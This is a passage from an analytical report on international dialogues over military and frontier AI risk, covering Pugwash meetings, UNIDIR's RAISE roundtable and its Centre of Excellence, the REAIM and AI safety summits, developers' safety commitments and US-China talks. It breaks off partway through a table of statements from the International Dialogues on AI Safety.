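Pugwash took up AI through its work on nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it co-hosted a webinar on AI and nuclear weapons. In July it helped host an assembly of Nobel laureates in Chicago, and Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists an off-the-record panel there on AI in nuclear command systems. The last morning of the Hiroshima conference included a 90-minute session on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons, according to Pugwash's *Conference Program* (2025).

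On 13 July 2026 Pugwash held a more focused meeting, described in its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*. Twenty specialists from fields including computer science, physics, law and industry discussed AI in early warning, command and arms control. They thought that keeping a person "in the loop" of a nuclear decision is not enough if AI selects what that person sees or shortens the time to think. They also found that AI companies often know little about nuclear matters, and that governments need to understand better how commercial AI systems work. The Berkeley participants had described much the same gap three years earlier. The Rome group encouraged Pugwash to do more, but the published summary gives no date for another session.

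Over the next three days, Pugwash helped organise a far larger assembly on AI and nuclear war on Vatican property at Castel Gandolfo. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that more than 200 participants, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, affirmed a joint declaration. A gathering of that size can attract attention, but the Rome workshop was closer to the small private discussions that built Pugwash's reputation.

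Pugwash's old contacts may also be useful. Its *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025) records that Hallberg visited Beijing and Chongqing in September 2025 and met the president of a Chinese disarmament association, who is also a vice-chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. Pugwash has since reported a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies.

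### What carries over to AI

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), Slaughter and Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, can also be compared to Pugwash.

Much of the Pugwash method would transfer to AI. AI researchers from rival countries share a technical language, as physicists did, and they can meet privately as individuals. They can also set up a standing committee and national groups at a small cost by the AI industry's standards. An AI dialogue would probably need the committee most, because Pugwash might have ended after one conference without its committee in London.

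The main difference between Pugwash and dialogue on AI is who employs the participants. A physicist who advised Washington or Moscow in 1960 could take an idea to the government that owned the weapons. An engineer at an AI developer has to convince her own management first, and even then the company cannot commit a government to anything. If an engineer from a competing company is also at the meeting, both have commercial reasons to hold back, even if they come from the same country and agree about the danger. According to the Rome summary, the leading AI companies influence the technology, how people understand the threats, and which kinds of restraint people consider realistic.

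AI is also harder to narrow down as a subject because it is a general-purpose technology, whereas negotiators could define a nuclear test and ban it. The Rome participants thought a single treaty or institution would probably not be enough and expected several layers of rules for particular uses. An AI version of Pugwash would therefore have no obvious equivalent of the test ban to work towards.

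A similar forum for AI would also face more competition for people's time. Cold War scientists had few other chances to meet their counterparts, but Slaughter and Chehadé already counted scores of AI governance initiatives in 2023.

Money might be easier to find. Karnofsky thought in 2019 that an influential series of conferences between top scientists would have little trouble raising $500,000 a year, and AI developers could easily afford that. But Eaton's sponsorship became a liability because people thought he favoured one side, and competitors and foreign governments would suspect the same of a developer that funded an AI Pugwash.

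## The UN disarmament institute's roundtable and its permanent centre

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a roundtable on military AI in March 2024 with help from Microsoft, and researchers from China, Russia and the United States have joined. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in AI, has given UNIDIR money for its dialogue on the subject. UNIDIR added a yearly conference in 2025 and, in June 2026, a centre that it calls permanent. Several of the same people have worked on all three, so each has built on the one before.

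### UNIDIR's status and finances

UNIDIR is an autonomous UN institute founded in 1980 and based in Geneva. The UN Secretary-General appoints its director, who has been the German lawyer Robin Geiss since 2021. A board of trustees approves its programme of work, so UNIDIR can start a dialogue once the trustees agree and a donor pays. Most UN offices would need a new mandate from states to do the same.

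UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) reports revenue of $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before. About 6 per cent came from the UN's regular budget. That subsidy pays for the director, an executive officer and a few briefings and events. In 2014 UNIDIR told the General Assembly that the subsidy guaranteed the director's independence. Almost everything else came from 44 donors, who earmarked 44 per cent of their money for particular purposes and another 49 per cent more loosely for research programmes. Only 7 per cent came without conditions, so Geiss could do little to replace the money if a donor stopped paying for work on AI.

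The European Union and Germany gave about $2 million each in 2025, together over a third of all voluntary contributions. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed, but the amounts were small. The United States, for example, gave $150,000, Russia $100,000 and China $20,000. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than any of the five except Britain.

### The roundtable and its six themes

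The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) first met in Bellagio, Italy. Afina and Persi Paoli, both of UNIDIR, describe it in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* as a multi-year initiative. South Korea was among its supporters. Participants reviewed how armed forces were using AI and chose six themes for further work.

- **Knowledge base.** States use words such as "autonomy" and "control" in different ways, and participants thought universal definitions were out of reach. They proposed a lexicon that would record how each state uses such terms, together with a list of risks.
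- **Trust building.** This covers trust between states, trust in the technology and trust in the people who make and use it. One proposal was for soldiers, officials, companies and civil society groups to take part in table-top exercises together.
- **The human element.** Many governments want a "human in the loop", but they do not agree on what the phrase means. Participants wanted a study of what people do at each stage, from designing a system to using it.
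- **Data practices.** In some places civilians commonly carry guns. A targeting system that learned from data collected elsewhere might mistake them for fighters.
- **Life cycle management.** An army that retires an AI system might sell it to a buyer who knows little about its history. The theme covers every stage from development to disposal.
- **Destabilisation.** AI could feed arms races or spread to new users, though participants found no consensus on what causes such effects.

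The themes are broad enough for almost any government to accept. However, participants gave UNIDIR the job of producing the lexicon and the list of risks, whereas the Berkeley workshop assigned no one to carry out its proposals. Money was already a concern at the first roundtable, where participants asked for seed funding for 2024 and 2025 and longer-term support after that.

### Who belongs to RAISE

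UNIDIR's *RAISE* names 26 members. Thirteen are researchers, mostly at universities and think tanks. Six have posts at companies, and four work for international organisations, including two at UNIDIR and one at the Red Cross. Only three work directly for government ministries: the Kenyan and Singaporean defence ministries and the Dutch foreign ministry. The list includes no one from a campaign group.

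The members come from a wide range of regions for such a small body. They include Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia. The American members include an engineer from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. India and Pakistan have one researcher each. Several members work in or on Africa, but Latin America has only one member, in Ecuador, and no member's listed employer is in an Arab country.

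The Russian and Chinese academies both belong to the state, so their researchers are probably in much the same position as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were.

The listed companies are Microsoft, Hitachi America, Fujitsu and two smaller firms, Advai and Cassi AI. All are American, British or Japanese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not listed, but some members have chosen not to be named, so an AI developer could be among them. If none is, the roundtable lacks the people who first see what a new model can do. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and can describe how customers use them, but it may not know everything OpenAI's testers found.

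### Microsoft's role

Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to armed forces, so it has a stake in any rules for military AI. It is also the company closest to RAISE. It has two people on the public list, and it hosted a session with UNIDIR on the six themes at a government summit in Seoul in September 2024. Bruun and colleagues' complaint about corporate influence applies to arrangements like this.

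A sponsor's influence would probably show more in the choice of subjects than in any single conclusion. The RAISE themes mostly concern how to build and use military AI responsibly, with less attention to which uses states should give up. Afina and Persi Paoli want to highlight "success stories" of AI in conflict, such as monitoring unexploded munitions, and they warn against exaggerated fears. They also expect companies that take part to gain the trust of shareholders and users. Suppliers would welcome all of this, but Afina and Persi Paoli also call for red lines, repeated legal reviews of AI weapons and ways to enforce compliance, which would cost suppliers money. Governments that buy military AI also have reason to prefer talking about responsible use, so the choice of themes is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence.

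UNIDIR presents RAISE as neutral and independent, and states that joining it implies no particular position on defence. According to a notice in the 2024 paper, the views in it are not necessarily those of UNIDIR's sponsors. UNIDIR also publishes what each donor gives, and Microsoft provided about 2 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2025. According to Maigné, in *AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'*, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing safety frameworks.

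Loy's argument is a good reason to invite Microsoft, but it does not explain why Microsoft should pay. The 2 per cent figure offers limited reassurance, because UNIDIR's accounts do not separate RAISE from its other work. A sum that is small for an institute with 77 posts could cover much of the cost of one roundtable. UNIDIR could show whether it does by publishing the roundtable's budget.

The concern is greater where companies help to write guidelines for their own industry. In February 2026 UNIDIR presented a proposed framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI, which it is developing with the UN human rights office. Arab48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026) lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defence Technology Foundation among the contributors, and reports that others preferred to stay anonymous. These three organisations all have people in RAISE.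 Companies know best which safeguards they could implement, and the human rights office should counterbalance their influence. But the framework will be voluntary, and outsiders cannot judge who shaped it while some contributors remain unnamed.

### The Global Conferences

RAISE has a fixed membership, but UNIDIR opened its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics to everyone. The first conference took place in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, according to Nhan Dan's *Experts warn about security and ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*. People of 53 nationalities submitted more than 245 abstracts.

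UNIDIR's attendance figures vary. Its annual report counts more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online, while its *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence* gives nearly 500 participants. UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026), an appeal to fund the next conference, claims that the first one reached over half a million people. That figure presumably includes anyone who saw a social media post about it, and it does not show how many people took part in a discussion.

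The conference came before the deadline for sending the UN Secretary-General views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239 (UNIDIR, 2026). Participants could therefore use the two days to improve their submissions. Only 18 submissions came from outside governments, so most of the organisations at the conference probably did not send one.

The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, came directly after the UN exchanges on military AI, so diplomats who had travelled to Geneva for those could stay on. The first day covered technology and the second governance. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists a crowded programme of panels, demonstrations, posters and talks, some only five minutes long. Palantir, an American supplier of military software, gave a demonstration. Helsing, a German defence company, joined Microsoft on a panel about industry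 practice. Andrew Reddie, who helped organise the 2023 Berkeley workshop, spoke about how armed forces adopt AI. No speaker represented OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Ambassadors from China, France and South Korea shared a panel on the role of non-state groups, and diplomats from Russia, Brazil and Egypt sat on another. American companies and universities sent several speakers, but the agenda lists no serving American official, so nobody on the programme could answer the Chinese or Russian diplomats on behalf of the US government.

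A conference like this helps people find out who works on what, and it gives researchers from poorer countries a chance to address diplomats. It is a bad place to test a sensitive proposal, because UNIDIR publishes a recording. The smaller roundtable is better for that. The 2026 conference produced no agreed statement. Its lasting products are the recording and a series of policy notes and webinars that UNIDIR prepared beforehand.

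UNIDIR planned the conference as an annual event, according to its *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025), but the second took place fifteen months after the first. Two months before the second conference, UNIDIR was still asking for contributions to make it more accessible and visible. Its account of that conference gives no date for a third.

### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference. In an interview for the launch, *A new home for AI governance* (UNIDIR, 2026), Geiss argued that many people were already working on AI governance, but in parallel processes that did not connect well. The Centre aims to sustain momentum between summits and major UN processes (UNIDIR, 2026).

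The work has three parts, which UNIDIR calls knowledge, dialogue and action. Knowledge means research on new risks, such as AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. Dialogue means regular exchanges among governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Action covers training and written guidance for bodies such as a defence ministry writing its first AI strategy.

UNIDIR runs the Centre, with expert input from an advisory council. A consultative Forum is open to governments, companies and other organisations. Both bodies are advisory, so participants can influence the Centre's work but apparently have no vote on its budget or on whether it continues.

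The Centre is mostly a new structure for existing work. Its team consists of Geiss and eight others, all from UNIDIR's security and technology programme, including Yasmin Afina, who is also a member of RAISE. Giacomo Persi Paoli headed the programme at the launch, but the Centre's page now names Francesca Bosco as acting head.

UNIDIR scheduled the Forum's launch for 22 October 2026 in New York, with Switzerland and Pakistan as partners. Arab48 reports that organisations join it as institutions and that it cannot bind states. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press report, called Geiss "vague" about exactly what the Forum would do. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists the industry framework, a lexicon of AI security terms, and the misuse of AI by armed groups as the Forum's subjects. Berliner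 Zeitung's *KI im Krieg* describes these as three further initiatives alongside the Forum. A company deciding whether to join would want to know which account is right, because commenting on drafts takes much less staff time than writing them.

Since the Forum's launch, UNIDIR has also published *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics* (2026), which came out of an interfaith dialogue, and *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026). It planned consultations with defence companies, software developers and investors for launch week, and it intends to help Switzerland with an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

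Much of this began before the Centre existed. The national guidelines were already available in draft, UNIDIR had presented the industry framework in February, and participants at the Bellagio meeting had proposed the lexicon in March 2024. Continuity helped the lexicon survive, because UNIDIR had staff to take it on, but it did not ensure quick progress. UNIDIR was still announcing the lexicon as a new initiative two and a half years later.

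### Who pays for the Centre

In its invitation to the launch reception, UNIDIR (2026) announced speeches by a Swiss state secretary and unnamed "founding partners". These are most likely Switzerland and Pakistan, since they hosted a briefing with UNIDIR that morning and later joined it in launching the Forum. Their support may be partly political rather than financial, since Pakistan gave UNIDIR only $5,000 in 2025, compared with about $950,000 from Switzerland.

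There is no good evidence that the five major nuclear powers fund the Centre in particular. The Associated Press report appears to say that all five do, but in Berliner Zeitung's version of the same remarks, Geiss was talking about funding for the institute, which matches UNIDIR's accounts.

The Centre's budget and the length of its donors' pledges are also unclear. UNIDIR's annual report, dated five weeks after the launch, includes a financial plan for 2027 but does not mention the Centre. The accounts show $1.2 million in early 2026 from a new donor, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva. The timing suggests a connection with the Centre in Geneva, but UNIDIR does not say what the money was for.

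### What "permanent" means

UNIDIR seems to use "permanent" to mean that the Centre has no planned end date. It created the Centre itself, and no known resolution obliges it to keep the Centre open. Most of its researchers do not have permanent jobs either. UNIDIR hires them as contractors through another UN agency and reserves UN staff contracts for programme heads, their deputies and core institutional posts. In 2025 it froze the creation of new positions and offered shorter contracts for vacant ones.

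UNIDIR expects revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million in 2027, which would reduce its balance to $6.4 million by the end of the year. A second year with the same deficit would leave about $2.2 million, roughly the minimum it wants to hold in reserve. UNIDIR calls the forecast conservative, and donors contributed $8.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $11.1 million in the whole of 2025.

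The UN's regular budget is unlikely to make up a shortfall. An assessment in December 2024 found that its subsidy to UNIDIR should cover five more posts, including three heads of programme. Funding those posts might have protected the head of the AI work from changes in donors' priorities. But the whole UN was short of money, and UNIDIR spent 2026 arguing against a 20 per cent cut.

There are still reasons to expect the Centre to last for some years. UNIDIR has existed for over four decades and has long relied on gifts. When its revenue fell by 11 per cent in 2025, it used money carried over from earlier years to continue its work. Raising money for work on AI is also probably easier at present than for most disarmament subjects, although donors' interest could shift to other subjects.

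The Centre is more likely to decline gradually than to close suddenly. If donors lost interest, UNIDIR could keep the Centre's name but reduce it to two or three researchers and a single Forum meeting each year. The Centre would still be permanent in UNIDIR's sense, but few people would be left to do the work between meetings.

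## Government summits with a new host each time

Governments can also keep a dialogue going without an institute like UNIDIR, as long as one of them offers to host the next meeting. Two series of AI summits have worked this way since 2023. Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The other series, which began as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, deals mainly with civilian AI, and its name has changed with its hosts. Both bring ministers together with companies, scientists and civil society groups. Neither has a permanent secretariat or its own budget.

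### REAIM in The Hague and Seoul

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, which called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. But the government wanted to take the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and involve more than states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

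The Netherlands held the REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* reports 2,000 attendees from 100 countries, including 80 government representatives. The programme had about 35 breakout sessions, 20 AI demonstrations and an academic forum. Fifty-seven states, including the United States and China, agreed a non-binding Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

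In that text, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the states wrote that the discussion with companies, academics and civil society needed to continue. South Korea's foreign minister announced in The Hague that his country would host the second summit.

Over 90 states sent representatives to the summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and 61 supported its Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint set out principles, such as holding people responsible for what military AI does. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. India and Israel also attended without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

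### Fewer endorsements in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit was postponed from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from Singapore's RSIS, suggests that states lost some momentum during the delay. Eighty-five states attended, and 35 endorsed the closing text, *Pathways to Action*, at the summit.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
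|---|---|---|---|
| Government attendance | 80 representatives | over 90 states | 85 states |
| States endorsing the text | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
| United States | endorsed | endorsed | did not endorse |
| China | endorsed | did not endorse | did not endorse |

Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the first of the two earlier texts. Waldersee (2026), in the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither, but Just Security, RSIS and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* all report that it endorsed the first.

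Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits on military AI but fear giving adversaries an advantage. UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than before.

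The text supports her explanation. In *Pathways to Action*, REAIM (2026) invites states to keep audit trails for military AI systems and to name an official who coordinates their responsible use. It also suggests joint table-top exercises and arrangements for communicating in a crisis, both of which the Berkeley participants had discussed in 2023. A government without a policy on military AI can easily agree that people should remain responsible for weapons, but it will find it harder to say which ministry should appoint the new official.

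The *A Coruña Declaration*, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 states, ten of which joined after the summit, including Australia, Japan and Kenya. Some governments need clearance from several ministries before endorsing a declaration, so the count on the closing day understated support. But 45 is still well below the 61 endorsements in Seoul, and slow clearance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

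China sent a deputy head of its foreign ministry's arms control department, who called for human control of weapons and support for the UN's role. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Beijing Daily reporter's interpretation that China distrusts vague principles of "responsible use", which might protect Western countries' lead. This interpretation fits China's stated preference for the UN.

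The United States is less hostile to REAIM than its missing signature suggests. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. The country also took part in one of the regional meetings held to prepare for the summit.

### Russia's exclusion and its objection

Because Russia invaded Ukraine, the hosts have not invited it. In a working paper for the UN exchanges of June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) called the REAIM summits "destructive". It argued that a narrow circle of countries is using them to write standards and will later present these to everyone else as ready-made solutions. It also asked who decides whether a state's use of military AI is "responsible", and by what criteria.

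More than 90 states took part in the REAIM summit in Seoul, and REAIM's texts bind none of them, so the claim about a narrow circle is exaggerated. But REAIM does have a route into the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. Russia cannot influence REAIM's texts at its meetings because it cannot attend them.

Inviting Russia would address only part of its complaint. Russia also rejects the idea of "responsible" use behind the REAIM summits, and it wants a dialogue among governments in which outsiders have a purely advisory role. To satisfy Russia, the hosts would have to change what REAIM is about as well as who attends.

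Some states that do attend share a milder form of this concern. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants in the regional meetings saw REAIM as led by the West. Several wanted to know how the hosts decide whom to invite.

### The regional consultations

REAIM's hosts held regional consultations between summits. The first round took place in 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online. Delegates from 14 countries came to the Nairobi meeting, according to defenceWeb's *Nairobi hosts workshop on AI in the military*. In 2025 Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened a second round, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. UNIDIR facilitated these meetings, and Afina attended all five.

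UNIDIR ran a table-top exercise at each regional meeting. In a fictional scenario, participants decided what assurances to demand when buying military AI, such as a swarm of surveillance drones, and then how to respond when something went wrong. Each exercise included participants from only one region, so American and Chinese officials could not work through an incident together.

The consultations seem to have had some effect on national policy. African participants reported that many of their countries' strategies on military AI had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and they partly credited the first round of consultations. These participants chose to attend, and the institute that ran the meetings collected their accounts. But the accounts concern actual government documents, and most dialogues lack such evidence of influence. Afina also found that many states that had refused to endorse the Blueprint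 kept attending the consultations.

Several Latin American states had objected to the Blueprint because they feared its wording on nuclear weapons would make such weapons seem legitimate. Their 2025 consultation, the last of the five, ended on 9 December, eight weeks before the summit. That left little time to change a text for which other governments were already seeking domestic approval. Only three Latin American states, Chile, Ecuador and Panama, are on Spain's list of endorsers.

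Participants also complained that they did not know which international body to ask about past summits, and that no mechanism preserved what earlier participants had learned. This mattered more because the officials in charge of the subject keep changing jobs. A few states said they had first seen the Blueprint at the Seoul summit. Sometimes different ministries of one government had received separate invitations, which caused friction between them. Participants proposed a permanent contact point for REAIM, a written strategy and a process for briefing newcomers.

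UNIDIR already provides part of this continuity. It says it has advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts in turn, beginning well before 2023 (UNIDIR, 2026). It can therefore tell a new host what went wrong last time, but it has no authority over the series, so the host can ignore its advice.

### What companies and civil society could do at REAIM

Non-state participants had many chances to speak. The secretary general of Amnesty International took part in the summit in The Hague, and in Seoul experts from companies and universities briefed policymakers on how AI works. Korean companies ran an exhibition there, where they could promote their products to visiting delegations. According to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the summit in A Coruña also had an exhibition area, as well as panels open to the press.

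UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also held a more private roundtable for companies in A Coruña, under the Chatham House Rule. Participants discussed how people might misuse military AI and where existing checks fall short. Companies are more likely to admit weaknesses in a meeting like this than at their own exhibition stands.

Only states are listed as endorsers. Civil society groups and companies could criticise or praise a text, but they did not have to promise anything. The endorsing states called on future hosts to strengthen REAIM's links with industry, but those hosts may ignore the request.

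Many states at the regional consultations also felt that the defence sector had been left out of discussions in recent years. A few wanted defence officials alone to handle the most sensitive topics. That would make some discussions franker, but it would exclude the outsiders who distinguish REAIM from ordinary military diplomacy.

### The wait for a fourth summit

The A Coruña summit ended with no host named for the next one. Three weeks later RSIS wrote that it was unclear whether there would be another summit, and Just Security reports that some had expected A Coruña to be the last. The Dutch government's Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain had recommended a permanent dialogue mechanism, but states left it out of *Pathways to Action*. RSIS found this unsurprising, because a new platform needs resources to keep it going.

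In June 2026, during the week of UN and UNIDIR meetings in Geneva, Kenya offered to host a military AI summit in 2027. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 April. Kenya had co-hosted the Seoul summit and hosted regional consultations in 2024 and 2025, so its government knew the process well.

The gaps between REAIM summits are fairly even and shorten slightly, at about 19, 17 and 14 months. The dates don't show that for about four months in early 2026, nobody could count on a fourth summit. If a series is regular when participants can expect the next meeting, REAIM was regular after The Hague but not after A Coruña.

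### The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, inviting a fairly small group of governments, companies and researchers to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two meetings, so the series began with more certainty about future hosts than REAIM has had recently.

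The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. South Korea hosted summits in both series within four months, and its foreign ministry presented them together as evidence of the country's leadership on AI. This helps to explain why a government would pay to host a summit.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave safety less attention, alongside subjects such as jobs and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

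India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's main focus was development, including poorer countries' access to computing power and the use of AI in farming and health care. Indian companies announced large investments in data centres that week. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, supported the closing declaration. It had much broader support than the Bletchley Declaration but set lower expectations for governments concerned about severe risks.

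Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The gaps between these summits have grown from about six months to sixteen.

Each host moved the agenda towards its own interests, but rotation was not the only cause of the shift. The United States changed government three weeks before the Paris summit, and Britain, the original host, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. Governments were losing interest in the language of AI safety anyway, and a permanent secretariat would have faced pressure to follow them, though it might have slowed the change by keeping older subjects on the agenda.

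### What happened to the developers' promises

The AI summits have obtained safety commitments from companies, which REAIM has not. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

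Suppose a company decides not to release any model that gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under the commitments, it should publish this rule in advance, test for that ability and explain what safeguards it would use. If the safeguards prove inadequate, the company has to stop. Outsiders can then compare its conduct with its published rule, even though no court will enforce the rule.

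The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days around the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the Seoul summit opened. Other signatories missed the deadline.

However, France did not make the commitments a main subject of its summit. The closing statement only "noted" them, and no official body was responsible for judging whether the frameworks met the terms agreed in Seoul. In New Delhi, developers made different voluntary promises about AI usage statistics and testing models in more languages. These may be useful, but they do not show whether the companies kept their earlier promises.

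The existing frameworks are now company policies, which each company can rewrite. A summit gave developers a deadline to publish something, but checking what they had published would have required a second summit with the same priorities, or staff who stayed on.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the most durable product of the AI summits, does have permanent staff. Governments backed this scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

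Bengio has remained chair throughout. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and independent experts write the text. A panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report contains, so governments cannot remove findings they dislike.

When the summits changed themes, this arrangement let the report keep examining whether AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of AI systems. France and India did not have to recruit a new chair or restart the review. Readers can also compare editions, which is hard to do with summit declarations on different themes.

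The report still depends on a single government, since Britain could withdraw the secretariat. It reviews evidence without recommending particular policies, and summit hosts do not have to discuss it. Its writers and reviewers hold a kind of dialogue, but mostly through comments on drafts and with little involvement from ministers and chief executives.

### What a host supplies and what it changes

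Hosting is expensive and takes a lot of work. Spain's Ministry of Finance (2025) records a request from a department of the foreign ministry to finance the A Coruña summit jointly with the city. The foreign and defence ministries organised the event with help from the digital ministry and the city council (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). None of this money or staff passes automatically to Kenya, whose officials have to raise funds and build a team themselves.

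A government that pays for a summit expects to choose its theme. *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said the time had come for practical steps after two texts about principles. Kenya has other priorities. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit* describes plans to help defence ministries prepare for AI and to write standards for buying it. Kenya also wants to prevent developing countries from becoming testing grounds for foreign weapons. These subjects overlap with Spain's, so REAIM's themes have changed less than those of the AI summits. But a new host can easily drop a previous host's project if nobody in its ministry supports it.

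Political attention varies too. The Dutch foreign minister spoke at the end of the first REAIM summit, and his South Korean counterpart chaired the ministerial meeting at the second. According to Spain's press notice, its foreign minister was due to speak in the closing session in A Coruña, but a director general closed the summit on the ministry's behalf. The change may have had an ordinary reason, though it is consistent with the smaller number of endorsements.

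Supporters of rotation can reply that a permanent host would have kept the dialogue narrower. No African government had hosted a REAIM summit before Kenya's offer. TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026) notes that Africa accounted for over 40 per cent of the world's armed conflicts in 2025 but is largely absent from the development of military AI. A summit in Nairobi should be easier for African officials and campaigners to attend, especially those who have had trouble getting visas. Hosting may also encourage a government to commit itself. Kenya was not among the first 35 states to endorse *Pathways to Action*, according to News Ghana's *Ghana Joins Military AI Governance Framework at Spain Summit*, but it had endorsed it by July.

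Summits also attract people who would not come to a working meeting. A president can invite other leaders and the heads of large companies, who are likely to accept if their rivals will be there and the world's press is watching. The Seoul commitments are good evidence of this, because 16 competing companies made the same promise at once. A routine meeting of officials in Geneva would probably not have persuaded them to sign. But the publicity also gives hosts a reason to announce something new rather than review old announcements.

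A host can leave the work between summits to others, as the AI summits did with the International AI Safety Report and REAIM has partly done with UNIDIR. The next two hosts are also in contact. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, met a senior Swiss arms control official in June 2026 and wrote that they had discussed practical connections between the two series, including work on security and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Their summits are two months apart, so Switzerland could take up unfinished work from Nairobi while the Kenyan officials who organised that summit are still in their posts.

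## Talks between China and the United States

Most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, but officials from the two countries have rarely met to discuss the risks. Scientists, retired officials and a few company employees have met more often, in unofficial talks that have continued in one form or another since 2019. The official (Track 1) talks began in Geneva in May 2024, stopped after one round and resumed in September 2026. Companies and scientists have no known role in them.

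### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western computer scientists and some specialists in law and public policy. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. FAR.AI, a Californian research group, helped to organise the early meetings, and the Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, now runs the series. Private donors rather than governments appear to fund it, but how much each donor gives is unclear.

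The group had met at least four times by July 2025. Each meeting ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories proposed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should register the most capable models |
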